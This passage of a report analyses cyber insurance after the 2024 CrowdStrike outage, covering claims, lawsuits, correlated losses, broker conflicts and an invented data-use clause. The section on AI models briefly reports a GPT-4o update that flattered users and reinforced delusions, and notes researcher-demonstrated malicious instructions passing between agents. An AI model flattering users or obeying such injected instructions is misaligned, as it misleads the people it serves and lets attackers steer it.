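Trout and colleagues describe another proposal, in which governments would license private organisations to check AI products that companies chose to submit. If a product passed, courts would initially presume in any lawsuit that the company had taken proper care. This presumption would attract more applicants than AIUC-1, which has no such effect in court, and would probably lower liability premiums. But if the checks were poor, people harmed by the product would find it harder to win compensation. Trout and colleagues also warn that a premature standard could get locked into law.

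They would rather rely on insurers to keep auditors honest, because an insurer that trusts a bad audit pays the resulting claims. The UK alone may have more than 500 firms offering some kind of AI assurance, and few if any are accredited by the national accreditation body, so insurers' scrutiny would be welcome. But insurers need enough information to judge an audit. Brundage and colleagues would give the full audit report to the developer's board, its executives and sometimes regulators, while outsiders might see only a summary or an edited version. An insurer could make the full report a condition of cover, but the developer's lawyers might object that sharing it could waive legal privilege.

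## The July 2024 CrowdStrike outage and losses that hit many policyholders at once

An audit or certificate covers one company at a time, so an insurer can't tell from it how many policyholders would claim at once if a supplier they share failed. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to computers running its Falcon software, which crashed millions of them. Nobody had attacked CrowdStrike or its customers. More than two years later, airlines, insurers and CrowdStrike are still arguing over who should pay.

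### How one file stopped 8.5 million computers

Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where it can stop malware that starts before other programs do. An error there halts the whole computer. CrowdStrike updates Falcon by sending it small files of detection rules, and in July 2024 customers could not choose when to receive them.

CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mistake made in February, when CrowdStrike introduced a new type of rule for attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. Rules of this type had 21 fields, but Falcon's code supplied only 20 values. This did no harm while every rule accepted any value in the last field, because Falcon never had to look that value up. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a particular value in that field. Falcon tried to read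 a twenty-first value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike missed several chances to catch the mistake. Its automated tests accepted any value in the last field, and the program that checks new files was written as if all 21 values would be available. Falcon had no safeguard against reading past the end of the list, and CrowdStrike released the file without first trying it on a small group of customers. The company has since added the missing checks, introduced staged releases and let customers decide when and where to install such files.

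CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the affected machines crashed again each time they restarted, before they could download a correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Computers running Linux or macOS were unaffected, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was disproportionately large because those devices included computers at airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency call centres. By 29 July about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online, by CrowdStrike's count.

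ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed* puts the cost to affected companies at $5.4 billion. Parametrix, a firm that models IT outages, estimated the same amount for Fortune 500 companies alone, excluding Microsoft, so the worldwide total was probably higher. Parametrix expected insurance to cover 10–20% of the $5.4 billion, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. CyberCube, another modelling firm, estimated insured losses of $400 million to $1.5 billion, at most about a tenth of annual cyber premiums worldwide. Both firms published their estimates within days of the outage, so these are not totals of claims paid.

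### Which policies responded

A cyber policy that covers only attacks would not have paid, because the outage was an accident. The policyholder needed cover for "system failure", which many large companies have but smaller ones often lack. Some policies also set a lower limit for failures at a supplier than for failures of the policyholder's own systems. Falcon is a supplier's software running on the policyholder's own computers, so a claim could plausibly fall under either limit.

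Policies cover lost income only after a waiting period, commonly 8 to 12 hours. Suppose a stoppage costs the manufacturer from the earlier examples $25,000 an hour. (This figure and those in the later examples are invented.) If the line stops for 20 hours, the manufacturer loses $500,000. With a 12-hour waiting period, the insurer pays for the last 8 hours, or $200,000. If engineers restart the line after 10 hours, the insurer pays nothing. Under some policies, if the stoppage outlasts the waiting period, the insurer pays from the first hour.

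Waiting periods therefore removed many small claims from the 2024 outage, which helps explain why insurers' share of the loss was so low. Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* mentions a 15-hour outage that affected Amazon Web Services customers in October 2025. Waiting periods would have reduced insurers' losses less in that case. A month later, a change to a configuration file spread across the internet company Cloudflare's network and took down many websites.

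Very large companies also bear much of the loss themselves. *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered* (Romero, 2026) reports that United Airlines has a $50 million retention on its cyber insurance. Lexington covers the next $15 million, and Homesite covers half of a $10 million layer above $45 million of other insurance. On 20 July 2026, Homesite asked a federal court in Illinois to declare that it owes United nothing.

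Homesite alleges that third parties had already compensated United and that United counted this money towards its retention instead of subtracting it from its claim. The difference could decide whether Homesite pays. For example, if United lost $110 million and received $30 million from others, counting the $30 million towards the retention would leave the insurers owing $60 million between them, including Homesite's full $5 million. Subtracting it first would reduce the loss to $80 million and the amount the insurers owe to $30 million, and Homesite would pay nothing. The policy excludes any loss that the policyholder has already collected from an "Outsource Provider or any other third party", but no court has yet tested Homesite's account of what United received.

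The two sides also dispute the travel certificates, hotels, meals and air miles that United gave its passengers. United says the law required them. Homesite says United called some of them "gestures of goodwill" and has not identified such a law. Southwest Airlines fared better in a similar dispute over a computer failure in 2016. Crowell & Moring's *Texas Federal Court Hands Cyber Policyholders Major Win* reports that in January 2026 the court read Southwest's policy broadly, to cover costs the airline would not have had without the interruption. The insurer in that case belongs to the Liberty Mutual group. United's policy may be worded differently, so the ruling is a limited guide.

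### The lawsuits against CrowdStrike

Shareholders accused CrowdStrike of hiding how poorly it tested its software. A federal judge in Texas dismissed their lawsuit in January 2026 because they had not shown an intent to defraud, Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026) reported. The shareholders did not appeal, and the judgment is final, according to CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its accounts.

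Airline passengers also lost their case because a court ruled that federal airline law overrides their claims. An appeals court upheld that decision on 20 May 2026. In September a passenger asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that appeals courts disagree about the law's scope (Curley (2026), in *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit*).

Delta's case against CrowdStrike matters most to insurers. Delta says it lost about $500 million and cancelled 7,000 flights. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that in May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta try to prove gross negligence. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* describes the same ruling as a setback for Delta, because the judge dismissed claims including fraud and product liability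 and suggested the contract might cap any damages. CrowdStrike's lawyer had earlier said the cap was in the "single-digit millions". Georgia courts generally don't let a company use such a cap to escape liability for gross negligence, so proving it could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to Delta. CrowdStrike says Delta refused its help, which could support an argument that Delta made its own losses worse.

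The parties were still gathering evidence when CrowdStrike filed its report for the quarter to 30 April 2026. Unnamed customers and third parties had also made claims. CrowdStrike had offered some customers settlements, which it described as immaterial in total and fully covered by its own insurance. Its other costs from the outage, after expected insurance payments, had reached about $196 million, under 4% of Parametrix's estimate of customers' losses. CrowdStrike's market value also fell by $25 billion in the eleven days after the outage, which gives it a strong reason to avoid another one.

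### Suing a coalition partner

After paying a claim, an insurer can usually seek to recover the money from whoever caused the loss, a right called subrogation. The insurer takes over the policyholder's legal claim with any weaknesses it has, including any cap on liability in the policyholder's contract with the vendor.

In the 20-hour stoppage, the insurer pays $200,000 and the manufacturer bears $300,000. If the vendor's contract caps its liability at the $90,000 annual fee, they can recover only that amount between them. Many US states let the policyholder recover its uninsured loss first, in which case the manufacturer would keep the full $90,000 and the insurer would get nothing.

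An insurer that is reluctant to sue a vendor therefore gives up very little in most years, but a great deal if a court finds gross negligence and sets the cap aside. With 600 such claims, the insurer has paid $120 million and could hope to recover much of it.

Liberty Mutual and the managing general agents in QuiltWorks could one day have to decide whether to sue CrowdStrike. A member that sued could lose access to telemetry, referrals or cheaper software for its clients. It would also need evidence from CrowdStrike, which holds the records of what Falcon did on each machine. Any claims data the member had shared with CrowdStrike might help the company argue that badly prepared clients caused much of their own loss.

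The member's reluctance to sue would cost others money. A reinsurer that had paid 40% of the claims would normally receive 40% of any recovery, and it has no partnership with CrowdStrike to protect. Policyholders also benefit when insurers recover money, because recoveries can lower later premiums. They may need their insurer's cooperation to recover their own uninsured losses.

Insurers already manage similar conflicts elsewhere. US car insurers often claim against each other and send many of these disputes to arbitration under a standing agreement. A security coalition could also agree to arbitrate disputes, state in writing that members keep their subrogation rights, and require the vendor to preserve evidence after an outage. A member could also let outside lawyers or its reinsurer decide whether to sue. It is unclear whether QuiltWorks' private contracts cover any of this.

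### The same average loss and a much worse bad year

The insurer's larger problem is having to pay all those claims at once. Imagine an insurer with 1,000 policies, each with a 2% chance a year of a single $1 million loss. It expects 20 claims, or $20 million. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year strays from the average, is:

*√(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) × $1 million ≈ $4.4 million*

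Claims above about $32 million would then be a one-in-200-year event.

In a variation of this example, 600 of the policyholders share a supplier that has a 1% chance each year of failing and causing them all a loss. Their chance of a loss from other causes is lowered to about 1.01%, so each one's total risk stays at 2%. The insurer still expects $20 million of claims a year, but if the supplier fails, the insurer pays $600 million to those policyholders and about $8 million to the other 400. The standard deviation of annual claims rises to about $59 million.

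An underwriter looking at the policies one by one would see no change, since each still has the same chance of the same loss. The insurer's results would look better in most years. Without a failure, its claims average about $14 million, and it has a 90% chance of going ten years without a failure. The insurer would therefore get little warning from its past claims.

European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a one-in-200-year loss. For this insurer, that means about $608 million instead of $32 million. It can pass some of the loss to a reinsurer, but a reinsurer that covers ten insurers whose clients use the same supplier has the same problem on a larger scale.

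### A security product, an AI model and a vulnerability

The example overstates the losses from a fault in a security product like Falcon. Some of the 600 policyholders would use computers that the fault did not affect, and others would recover within the waiting period. The fix would also be the same for everyone. Even so, all the claims would arrive in the same week, when repair firms were busiest.

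For AI models, the 600 are companies whose agents depend on one developer. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together account for over 80% of deployments, so the largest of them must have at least 27%. These shares measure use rather than possible loss, which also depends on what each company uses the model for. A company that uses a model to summarise emails would barely notice a day without it, while one that relies on it to approve payments might have to stop trading.

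A shared model can also fail without an outage. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, found that it was flattering users and reinforcing delusions, and reversed the change a week later. A comparable mistake in a model that approves refunds could cost hundreds of companies money without stopping their systems, and a waiting period would not reduce those claims. Developers also retire models, and all the customers using a retired model may have to adapt to a replacement at once.

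Trout and colleagues say the danger is limited because each developer runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and most companies that build on these models keep a backup with another developer. If backups worked for half of the 600, a year with a failure would cost a little over $300 million instead of $608 million. But some attacks could affect several developers' models, such as malicious instructions that pass from one agent to another. So far, only researchers have demonstrated such attacks. Insurers rely on exclusions and low limits, and Trout and colleagues say nobody systematically tracks how many agents depend on the same few developers.

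Attackers may exploit a vulnerability in a shared supplier's product while the supplier is working normally. The number of claims then depends on how many policyholders patch before attackers reach them. If 70% of the 600 policyholders patch in time and attackers break into half of the rest, 90 policyholders claim $90 million in total. If 90% patch in time, 30 claim $30 million. Frontier models could let attackers hit more companies in a week, since each break-in would need less work from skilled people.

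Insurers find it hard to judge the size of this effect because developers keep some of the most capable models from the public. Ed Pocock of the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re describes restricted models, such as Claude Mythos Preview, as a fourth category alongside open-source, open-weight and proprietary models. He argues that insurers need to know how a model behaves in practice, and that current benchmarking methods must improve a great deal. AISI's tests on simulated networks help, but an insurer also needs to know how quickly someone could use the model to attack a particular firewall that, say, 600 of its clients own.

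### When a shared vendor is still worth having

An insurer's clients may still be better off using a popular security product. A good vendor may prevent many ordinary losses, and it can send a new defence to all 600 clients within hours. Splitting the clients equally among six vendors, each with a 1% chance of failing, would reduce the standard deviation from $59 million to about $24 million. But the chance of at least one failure a year would rise to nearly 6%, and some of the six vendors might protect their customers less well.

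The table assumes that a shared product cuts the 600 clients' ordinary risk from 2% to about 1%. No published evidence establishes that Falcon or any other product does this.

| Shared product | Average yearly claims | Standard deviation | Claims in a failure year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | $4.4 million | None |
| 1% chance of failure, costing $1 million per client | $20 million | $59 million | $608 million |
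| 0.1% chance of failure, costing $1 million per client | $14.7 million | $19 million | $608 million |
| 1% chance of failure, costing $100,000 per client | $14.7 million | $7 million | $74 million |

The last row is probably closest to the 2024 outage, since most computers were working again within days and many losses fell below waiting periods or retentions. On that row's figures, the insurer would be better off if its clients used the product. In the third row, the insurer also saves money on average, but a failure could still bankrupt it. A one-in-200-year capital test would miss this danger because the failure is a one-in-1,000-year event.

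An insurer can weigh the two effects with a simple sum:

*yearly benefit = fall in ordinary claims − (chance of failure × clients hit × cost per client) − cost of extra capital*

Suppose extra capital costs 5% a year. If a failure costs $1 million per client, the product saves about $6 million in ordinary claims and adds about $6 million in expected failure losses. The insurer also needs $576 million more capital, which costs $29 million a year, so the product leaves it much worse off. If a failure costs $100,000 per client instead, the expected failure loss is $600,000 and the extra capital costs about $2 million, which leaves a benefit of about $3 million a year.

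To do this in practice, the insurer must find out which policyholders use the product and which of their operations would stop without it. Outside scans often can't detect software like Falcon, so the insurer would have to ask clients or the vendor. It also needs the likely length of a stoppage, the income lost per hour and the waiting period in each policy. For an AI model, it should also check that clients have tested their backups. To measure the fall in ordinary claims, it must compare users of the product with similar clients that use something else.

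The chance of failure is hardest to estimate because large failures are rare. Information about the vendor's near misses and release procedures would help. If a vendor sends each update to 1% of customers and watches for crashes before sending it to the rest, a fault like the one in July 2024 should hit about 6 of the 600 clients. Staged releases also delay new protection for the other clients, so an insurer that wants them has to ask how long each stage lasts.

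## Who sets the rules, who is paid and who sees the data

Staged releases and data feeds cost money, and somebody has to decide whether to require them, who pays for them and who sees the results. The ten arrangements below differ widely on these points. A dash means that the answer is unclear from public documents.

| Case | Convenor | Admission | Who decides | Source of money | Data shared | Independent check | Exit |
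|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project QuiltWorks | CrowdStrike | CrowdStrike chooses | CrowdStrike leads; no published votes | Falcon sales; partners' services | Scan results and telemetry; claims data promised | — | 90 days' notice, if standard partner terms apply |
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic | Anthropic chooses | Anthropic, with the US government at the top tier | Fees for models | Some lessons between members | — | Anthropic can withdraw access |
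| Critical Defense Program | Palo Alto Networks | — | — | Sales of firewalls and services | Unpublished flaws; anonymised attack data | — | — |
| 2018 Cisco and Apple offer | Cisco, Apple, Aon and Allianz | Product users, after Aon's assessment | Allianz | Product sales; premiums | Aon's findings | Allianz evaluated the products | — |
| Risk Protection Program | Google Cloud | Google Cloud customers | Each insurer | Cloud sales; premiums | A report, if the customer sends it | Google's tool applies an outside benchmark | — |
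| Cyber Catalyst | Marsh | Any vendor could enter free | Six of eight insurers | Marsh, apparently | Vendors' evidence | Insurers' votes | — |
| CyberAcuView | Seven insurers | Owners; others by invitation | The owners | The owners, apparently | Members' claims data | — | — |
| Cyber Industry Steering Group | Moody's | — | — | — | Research; no known claims pool | — | — |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | Companies apply | AIUC | Investors; insurance business | Test results | Outside auditors examine evidence | — |
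| CoSAI | OASIS | Sponsorship for a vote | One vote per sponsor | Sponsors | Published guidance and code | Anyone can inspect the work | Published work stays free to use |

Few of the organisers explain how a member or customer can leave, or what happens to its data afterwards.

A vendor-led coalition can act quickly because one company already has the customers, telemetry and money. Palo Alto can send out a firewall rule within hours. But the vendor also decides which competitors to admit, and customers usually need its products to benefit.

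As a broker, Marsh could bring competing insurers and rival vendors together in Cyber Catalyst, but it couldn't commit any insurer to a discount. Insurers are good judges of what to prioritise because they know what losses cost and pay for their own mistakes. But in CyberAcuView they own the data pool, and policyholders have no known say in how insurers use it.

A standards company such as AIUC can revise its requirements every quarter, but it depends on attracting applicants, and AIUC also sells the insurance. OASIS is a neutral host and can treat its sponsors equally. However, it has no telemetry or claims data, and its open process is poorly suited to work on flaws that haven't been fixed.

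### Can a vendor define good practice?

When the insurers joined QuiltWorks, Daniel Bernard of CrowdStrike described the combination of technology, repair and financial protection as "how CrowdStrike defines the standard". CrowdStrike also said that insurers were "raising the bar", and that QuiltWorks helps clients build the controls they need to get and keep cover. The insurers that are tightening their requirements are therefore in a coalition with a company that sells help in meeting them. None of these companies has said that clients must buy CrowdStrike's Falcon.

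CrowdStrike has a good argument for taking the lead because it sees real attacks on its customers' computers every day and can change its advice overnight, while a committee with less information might need months. On CrowdStrike's *Project QuiltWorks* web page, Bernard also promises help to every enterprise "irrespective of their technology stack". But Falcon supplies much of the method, so a company that uses a competitor's software may have to install Falcon, at least for the assessment.

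CrowdStrike's advice could be sound and still omit more important measures. Hardening came out best in Marsh McLennan's study, but it often requires no new product, so a vendor has less reason to emphasise it than to promote a feature of its own software.

Accepting equivalent products would solve only part of the problem, because somebody has to decide which products are equivalent. Take the manufacturer with the $60,000 security software and the coalition vendor's $90,000 alternative. (The figures in this and later examples are invented.) The coalition accepts equivalents, but the vendor decides what qualifies, and a comparison costs $40,000 and takes four months. With its policy due for renewal in six weeks, the manufacturer will probably switch to the vendor's product. The maker of the cheaper software could pay for the comparison, but it might have to show a competitor how its product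 works.

It would be fairer to require a result, such as restarting the production line from backups within 48 hours, which some companies could achieve without buying anything. It would also be fairer to have an independent laboratory put every product, including the convenor's, through the same test. The coalition should publish each proposed requirement with the evidence for it, so that rivals can object before it takes effect.

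The vendor could propose requirements but not vote on them. Insurers and customers would vote separately, and both groups would have to approve each requirement. Cyber Catalyst kept Marsh and Microsoft out of the vote but gave customers no vote either. To stay within competition law, the coalition should issue only recommendations, which each insurer is free to ignore. In an emergency, the vendor could issue a temporary recommendation that lapses after 60 days unless both groups approve it, which would preserve most of the coalition's speed.

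### Whom does the broker serve?

A broker advises the buyer but often earns its commission from the insurer. This works tolerably well if the buyer knows the size of the commission and the broker earns about the same whichever insurer the buyer chooses.

The broker Marsh used to collect contingent commissions, which are extra payments from insurers based on how much business a broker brings them or how profitable that business is. Insurance Journal (2010) reported that Marsh received $845 million of them in 2003. On 14 October 2004 Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, sued Marsh, alleging that it had steered clients to insurers it favoured and had asked for fictitious bids to make sure those insurers won.

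A broker's favoured insurer might offer a policy for $200,000. Another insurer would have charged $180,000, but at the broker's request it submits a fictitious bid of $220,000. The client takes the $200,000 policy, believing it is the cheapest.

Marsh settled with the New York Attorney General on 30 January 2005 without admitting or denying the allegations. In the *Agreement Between the Attorney General of the State of New York* (2005), it promised to pay affected clients $850 million over four years, roughly what it had collected in contingent commissions in 2003. It also apologised and acknowledged that some employees had "unlawfully deceived their customers".

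The settlement allowed Marsh to accept only a fee from the client, a commission fixed in advance, or both. It banned contingent commissions and payments for choosing which insurers could bid. Marsh had to disclose any commission and get the client's written consent before the policy took effect. It also had to show clients every quote it received, and tell each client every year what insurers and other third parties had paid it for that client's business. For five years, a board committee monitored compliance and the state's insurance superintendent could examine Marsh annually.

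Contingent commissions remained legal. Liberty Mutual, now a QuiltWorks member, fought Spitzer's allegations and in 2008 won a state appeals court ruling that the commissions were lawful. Defenders argue that a broker paid partly on an insurer's profits has a reason to help clients avoid losses. In 2010 officials in New York, Illinois and Connecticut lifted the bans on Marsh, Aon and Willis accepting the commissions, so that large and small brokers would follow the same rules. Aon and Willis said they had no plans to resume taking them.

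Marsh's *Compensation guide for US clients* says its main US broking business now takes no contingent commissions on domestic placements, with exceptions such as employee health benefits. Marsh & McLennan Agency, which serves mid-sized companies, does take them. Marsh also reports receiving payments from insurers based on volume or profitability in parts of its international business. The manufacturer, with revenue of $240 million, would therefore want to know which part of Marsh it was dealing with.

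Since 2011, the New York State Insurance Department's *Producer Compensation Transparency* has required most brokers to describe their role to buyers, disclose whether an insurer or other third party will pay them for the sale, and explain that the payment may vary. They have to disclose the amount, and what they would have earned from the other quotes they presented, only if the buyer asks. Most renewals are exempt unless the buyer asks.

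The Risk and Insurance Management Society, which represents corporate insurance buyers, objected that the rule left the burden on buyers. Opponents in the industry thought the rule went too far, but they lost their appeal in the New York courts in 2012 (*Matter of Sullivan Fin. Group, Inc. v Wrynn*). Other states have their own rules; Arkansas, for instance, makes brokers and agents tell new customers whether they represent the customer or the insurer, according to NAIC's *Compensation Disclosure Requirements for Producers*.

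New York's rule may not cover the payments that matter most in a coalition with a security vendor. It applies only to payments based at least partly on the insurance contract, and a fee for recommending software might depend only on the software sale. Marsh discloses that it sometimes receives payments for referring clients to other service providers, but there is no public evidence that CrowdStrike pays Marsh or Lockton for referrals. If a vendor did pay a broker 10% of a $90,000 software contract, the broker would earn $9,000 by persuading the manufacturer to spend $30,000 more than it needs to.

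Information about clients can also be worth money. Marsh's *Leading the way in transparency* describes a tool that shows insurers the names of clients with upcoming renewals, along with "certain other information". Insurers pay Marsh for the consulting service that includes this tool. The tool can help clients by attracting more bids, but a client with a worrying scan report has reason to ask whether insurers could see any of the findings through it.

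A broker could still help clients a lot inside a coalition. It can object when a vendor and an insurer want to use scan results against a client, and it has enough clients for both to listen. It can also compare the coalition's insurance with offers from elsewhere. To give clients reason to trust the broker, the coalition could revive the disclosure terms of the 2005 settlement and extend them to vendors. Before a client bought software or insurance, the broker would disclose every payment from another member, in dollars and without being asked. It would also seek a quote from at least one insurer outside the coalition. A broker that takes a vendor's money should still have no vote on which products qualify, because disclosure doesn't remove the temptation to favour that vendor.

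### Can insurers use security data against a client?

International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, had 150 employees, according to Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*. In April 2022 it bought a cyber policy from Travelers, worth $1 million according to Reed Smith (2022). ICS had stated in its application that it used multifactor authentication for administrative access. It suffered a ransomware attack in May.

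Travelers alleged that its investigation of the attack found multifactor authentication only on the firewall, not on the server. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) reports that the insurer asked a federal court in July to rescind the policy, which means treating it as if it had never existed. In August, ICS agreed to the rescission and to having no cover for any past, present or future claim (Insurance Journal, 2022).

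Because ICS agreed, the court never had to decide whether somebody had lied or had misunderstood the form. The difference may not have mattered legally. Lockton's *Travelers v. ICS underscores need to respond carefully* explains that a US insurer can generally rescind a policy if the client concealed, even unintentionally, a fact that mattered to the decision to insure. The fact doesn't have to matter to the claim. A company could therefore lose its cover for an email fraud because it gave a wrong answer about an unrelated server.

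Travelers relied on a signed application and an investigation, and had no live feed from ICS's systems. With one, Travelers could have warned ICS about the server in April, or kept quiet and used the data against ICS after the attack. Keeping quiet would have been risky, because US courts often find that an insurer has given up the right to rescind a policy if it learns the truth and keeps collecting premiums.

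An insurer's contracts with the client and the vendor mainly determine whether it may use such data, and CrowdStrike has not published its terms with the insurance members. Insurers have fair reasons to want the data, since it can help them avoid making careful clients subsidise careless ones and avoid paying clients that lied to get their policies.

A coalition might offer a compromise in which security data can lower a premium but never raise it. This protects clients less than it seems to. Take an insurer with 100 clients that each pay $100,000, for a total of $10 million. It gives the 50 with the best data a 20% discount. To collect the same total, it has to raise the standard premium:

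*$10 million ÷ (50 + 50 × 0.8) = $111,111*

The careful clients now pay $88,889 and the others pay 11% more than before, although the insurer can truthfully say it has charged nobody extra because of their data.

Separate rules for prices and claims would be more useful. At renewal, an insurer could set the price using a short summary that the client has checked, such as the share of machines patched within 14 days, and a client that disliked the price could go elsewhere. After a loss, the insurer would not be allowed to use the coalition's data to penalise a client for a weakness the client was already repairing. The vendor would keep the detailed telemetry, so the insurer's staff couldn't search it for reasons not to pay.

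### Small companies and outsiders

In August CrowdStrike acknowledged that most small and medium-sized businesses lack the resources and expertise to use QuiltWorks' capabilities on their own. The managed service providers that bring QuiltWorks to these businesses can cut the cost by sharing specialists among many clients, but the saving may not be enough.

A hypothetical 40-person machine shop has a 2% chance each year of a cyber incident that would cost it $500,000, so its expected loss is $10,000 a year. If the required monitoring and testing cost $30,000 a year, the shop would lose money on them even if they prevented every attack. It may go without insurance, or be tempted to claim on the application that it has controls it lacks. The shop also makes parts for the brake manufacturer, and its calculation leaves out the manufacturer's losses, though an attacker who got into the shop's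 systems might use them to reach the manufacturer.

Insurers can fairly reply that they have no duty to cover every company at a loss, and that lenient requirements would raise everyone else's premiums. A coalition could instead set a cheaper basic tier for small companies, requiring multifactor authentication, automatic updates and backups that attackers can't reach from the main network. A company that failed to meet these requirements would get written reasons and 90 days to fix the problem. Members could pay for some of the help through a levy. If they earned $100 million a year from the coalition's services, a 1% levy would fund $5,000 of repairs for each of 200 small companies. Small companies should also elect one of the customers' voting representatives, because large customers may not notice a requirement that costs $30,000 to meet.

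People who never bought anything from the coalition have even less influence. Suppose a partner rushes a repair at a hospital, the booking system fails, and a patient's operation is delayed. CrowdStrike describes QuiltWorks as "neither a product nor a single service", so the patient may struggle to find out which company made the mistake, and has no contract with any of them. Airline passengers had little success in court after the 2024 outage, even though CrowdStrike's software was known to have caused it.

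Unlimited liability to everyone affected could drive repair firms away and leave hospitals exposed for longer. A more modest arrangement would name one company responsible for each job and require it to carry, say, $10 million of liability insurance that covers harm to outsiders. After a serious failure, an independent investigator would publish the causes within 60 days, leaving out details that would help attackers. A small compensation fund could pay minor claims without a lawsuit, while larger claims would still go to court. Members' insurers would keep their subrogation rights, which let them recover what they have paid out from the company at fault, so belonging to the coalition would not protect a company from a large bill.

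### A sample clause on data use

The clause below is invented. "Security data" means telemetry, scan results and repair records that members collect from a customer's systems through the coalition.

1. **Purpose.** Members may use a customer's security data only to protect that customer. They may also share technical details of attacks, without identifying the customer, to protect others. Any other use needs the customer's separate written consent, and a customer that refuses keeps the same protection.
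2. **Price.** With that consent, an insurer may use an agreed summary of the data to set the price at renewal. The customer must first have 30 days to correct the summary. The insurer may not use the data to change the price during the policy year.
3. **Claims.** An insurer may use the data to establish the cause and cost of a loss. It may not use them to refuse or reduce a claim, or to cancel or rescind a policy, because of a weakness that the customer was repairing under an agreed plan. This protection does not cover answers that the customer knew were false.
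4. **Audit.** Members must record who looks at the data and why. Each year an auditor chosen by the customers' representatives checks these records and publishes the results.
5. **Leaving.** A customer may leave on 30 days' notice and take its data in a commonly used format. Members then delete their copies within 90 days, except for records that the law or an open claim requires them to keep.
6. **Enforcement.** Each insurer must include parts 2 and 3 in its policies. Customers may enforce the whole clause themselves.

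Part 1 separates protection from everything else, so a company doesn't have to accept a pricing feed to get help with an attack. It still lets a vendor warn other customers about an attacker's address or malware, but pooling claims data would need separate consent.

The 30 days in part 2 matter because scanners can make mistakes, such as attributing a neighbouring company's unpatched server to the manufacturer. Raising prices only at renewal gives the manufacturer time to find another insurer, but if the manufacturer's security deteriorates, the current insurer has an underpriced policy for some months.

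Insurers would probably resist part 3 the most. It would have protected ICS's claim if ICS had reported its unprotected server and been following an agreed plan to fix it. It would not protect a customer that knowingly gave a false answer on its application, or one that made an innocent mistake and had no repair plan. Customers would therefore have a strong reason to scan their systems before signing the form. The plan needs deadlines, because otherwise a customer could delay the repair for years and remain protected.

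Part 4 provides for an auditor because a customer can't see who at an insurer opens its files. The auditor could notice, for instance, that claims staff had searched the telemetry of every customer with a large loss. The members would pay the auditor, but the customers' representatives would choose it, so it would have less reason to please the members.

Part 5 makes leaving less expensive for the manufacturer, which would otherwise have to rebuild two years of security records for its next vendor. The exception for open claims stops a customer from erasing evidence while an insurer is investigating. Members could not remove what they had already learned from the data, such as a general estimate of how often an unpatched device leads to a claim.

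Part 6 is necessary because a promise in a coalition's charter doesn't automatically change an insurance policy. It also departs from the 2005 Marsh settlement, which gave rights only to the attorney general, the superintendent and Marsh. If Marsh broke its promises, its clients had to rely on those officials to enforce them. Under part 6, the manufacturer could go to court itself if an insurer misused its data.
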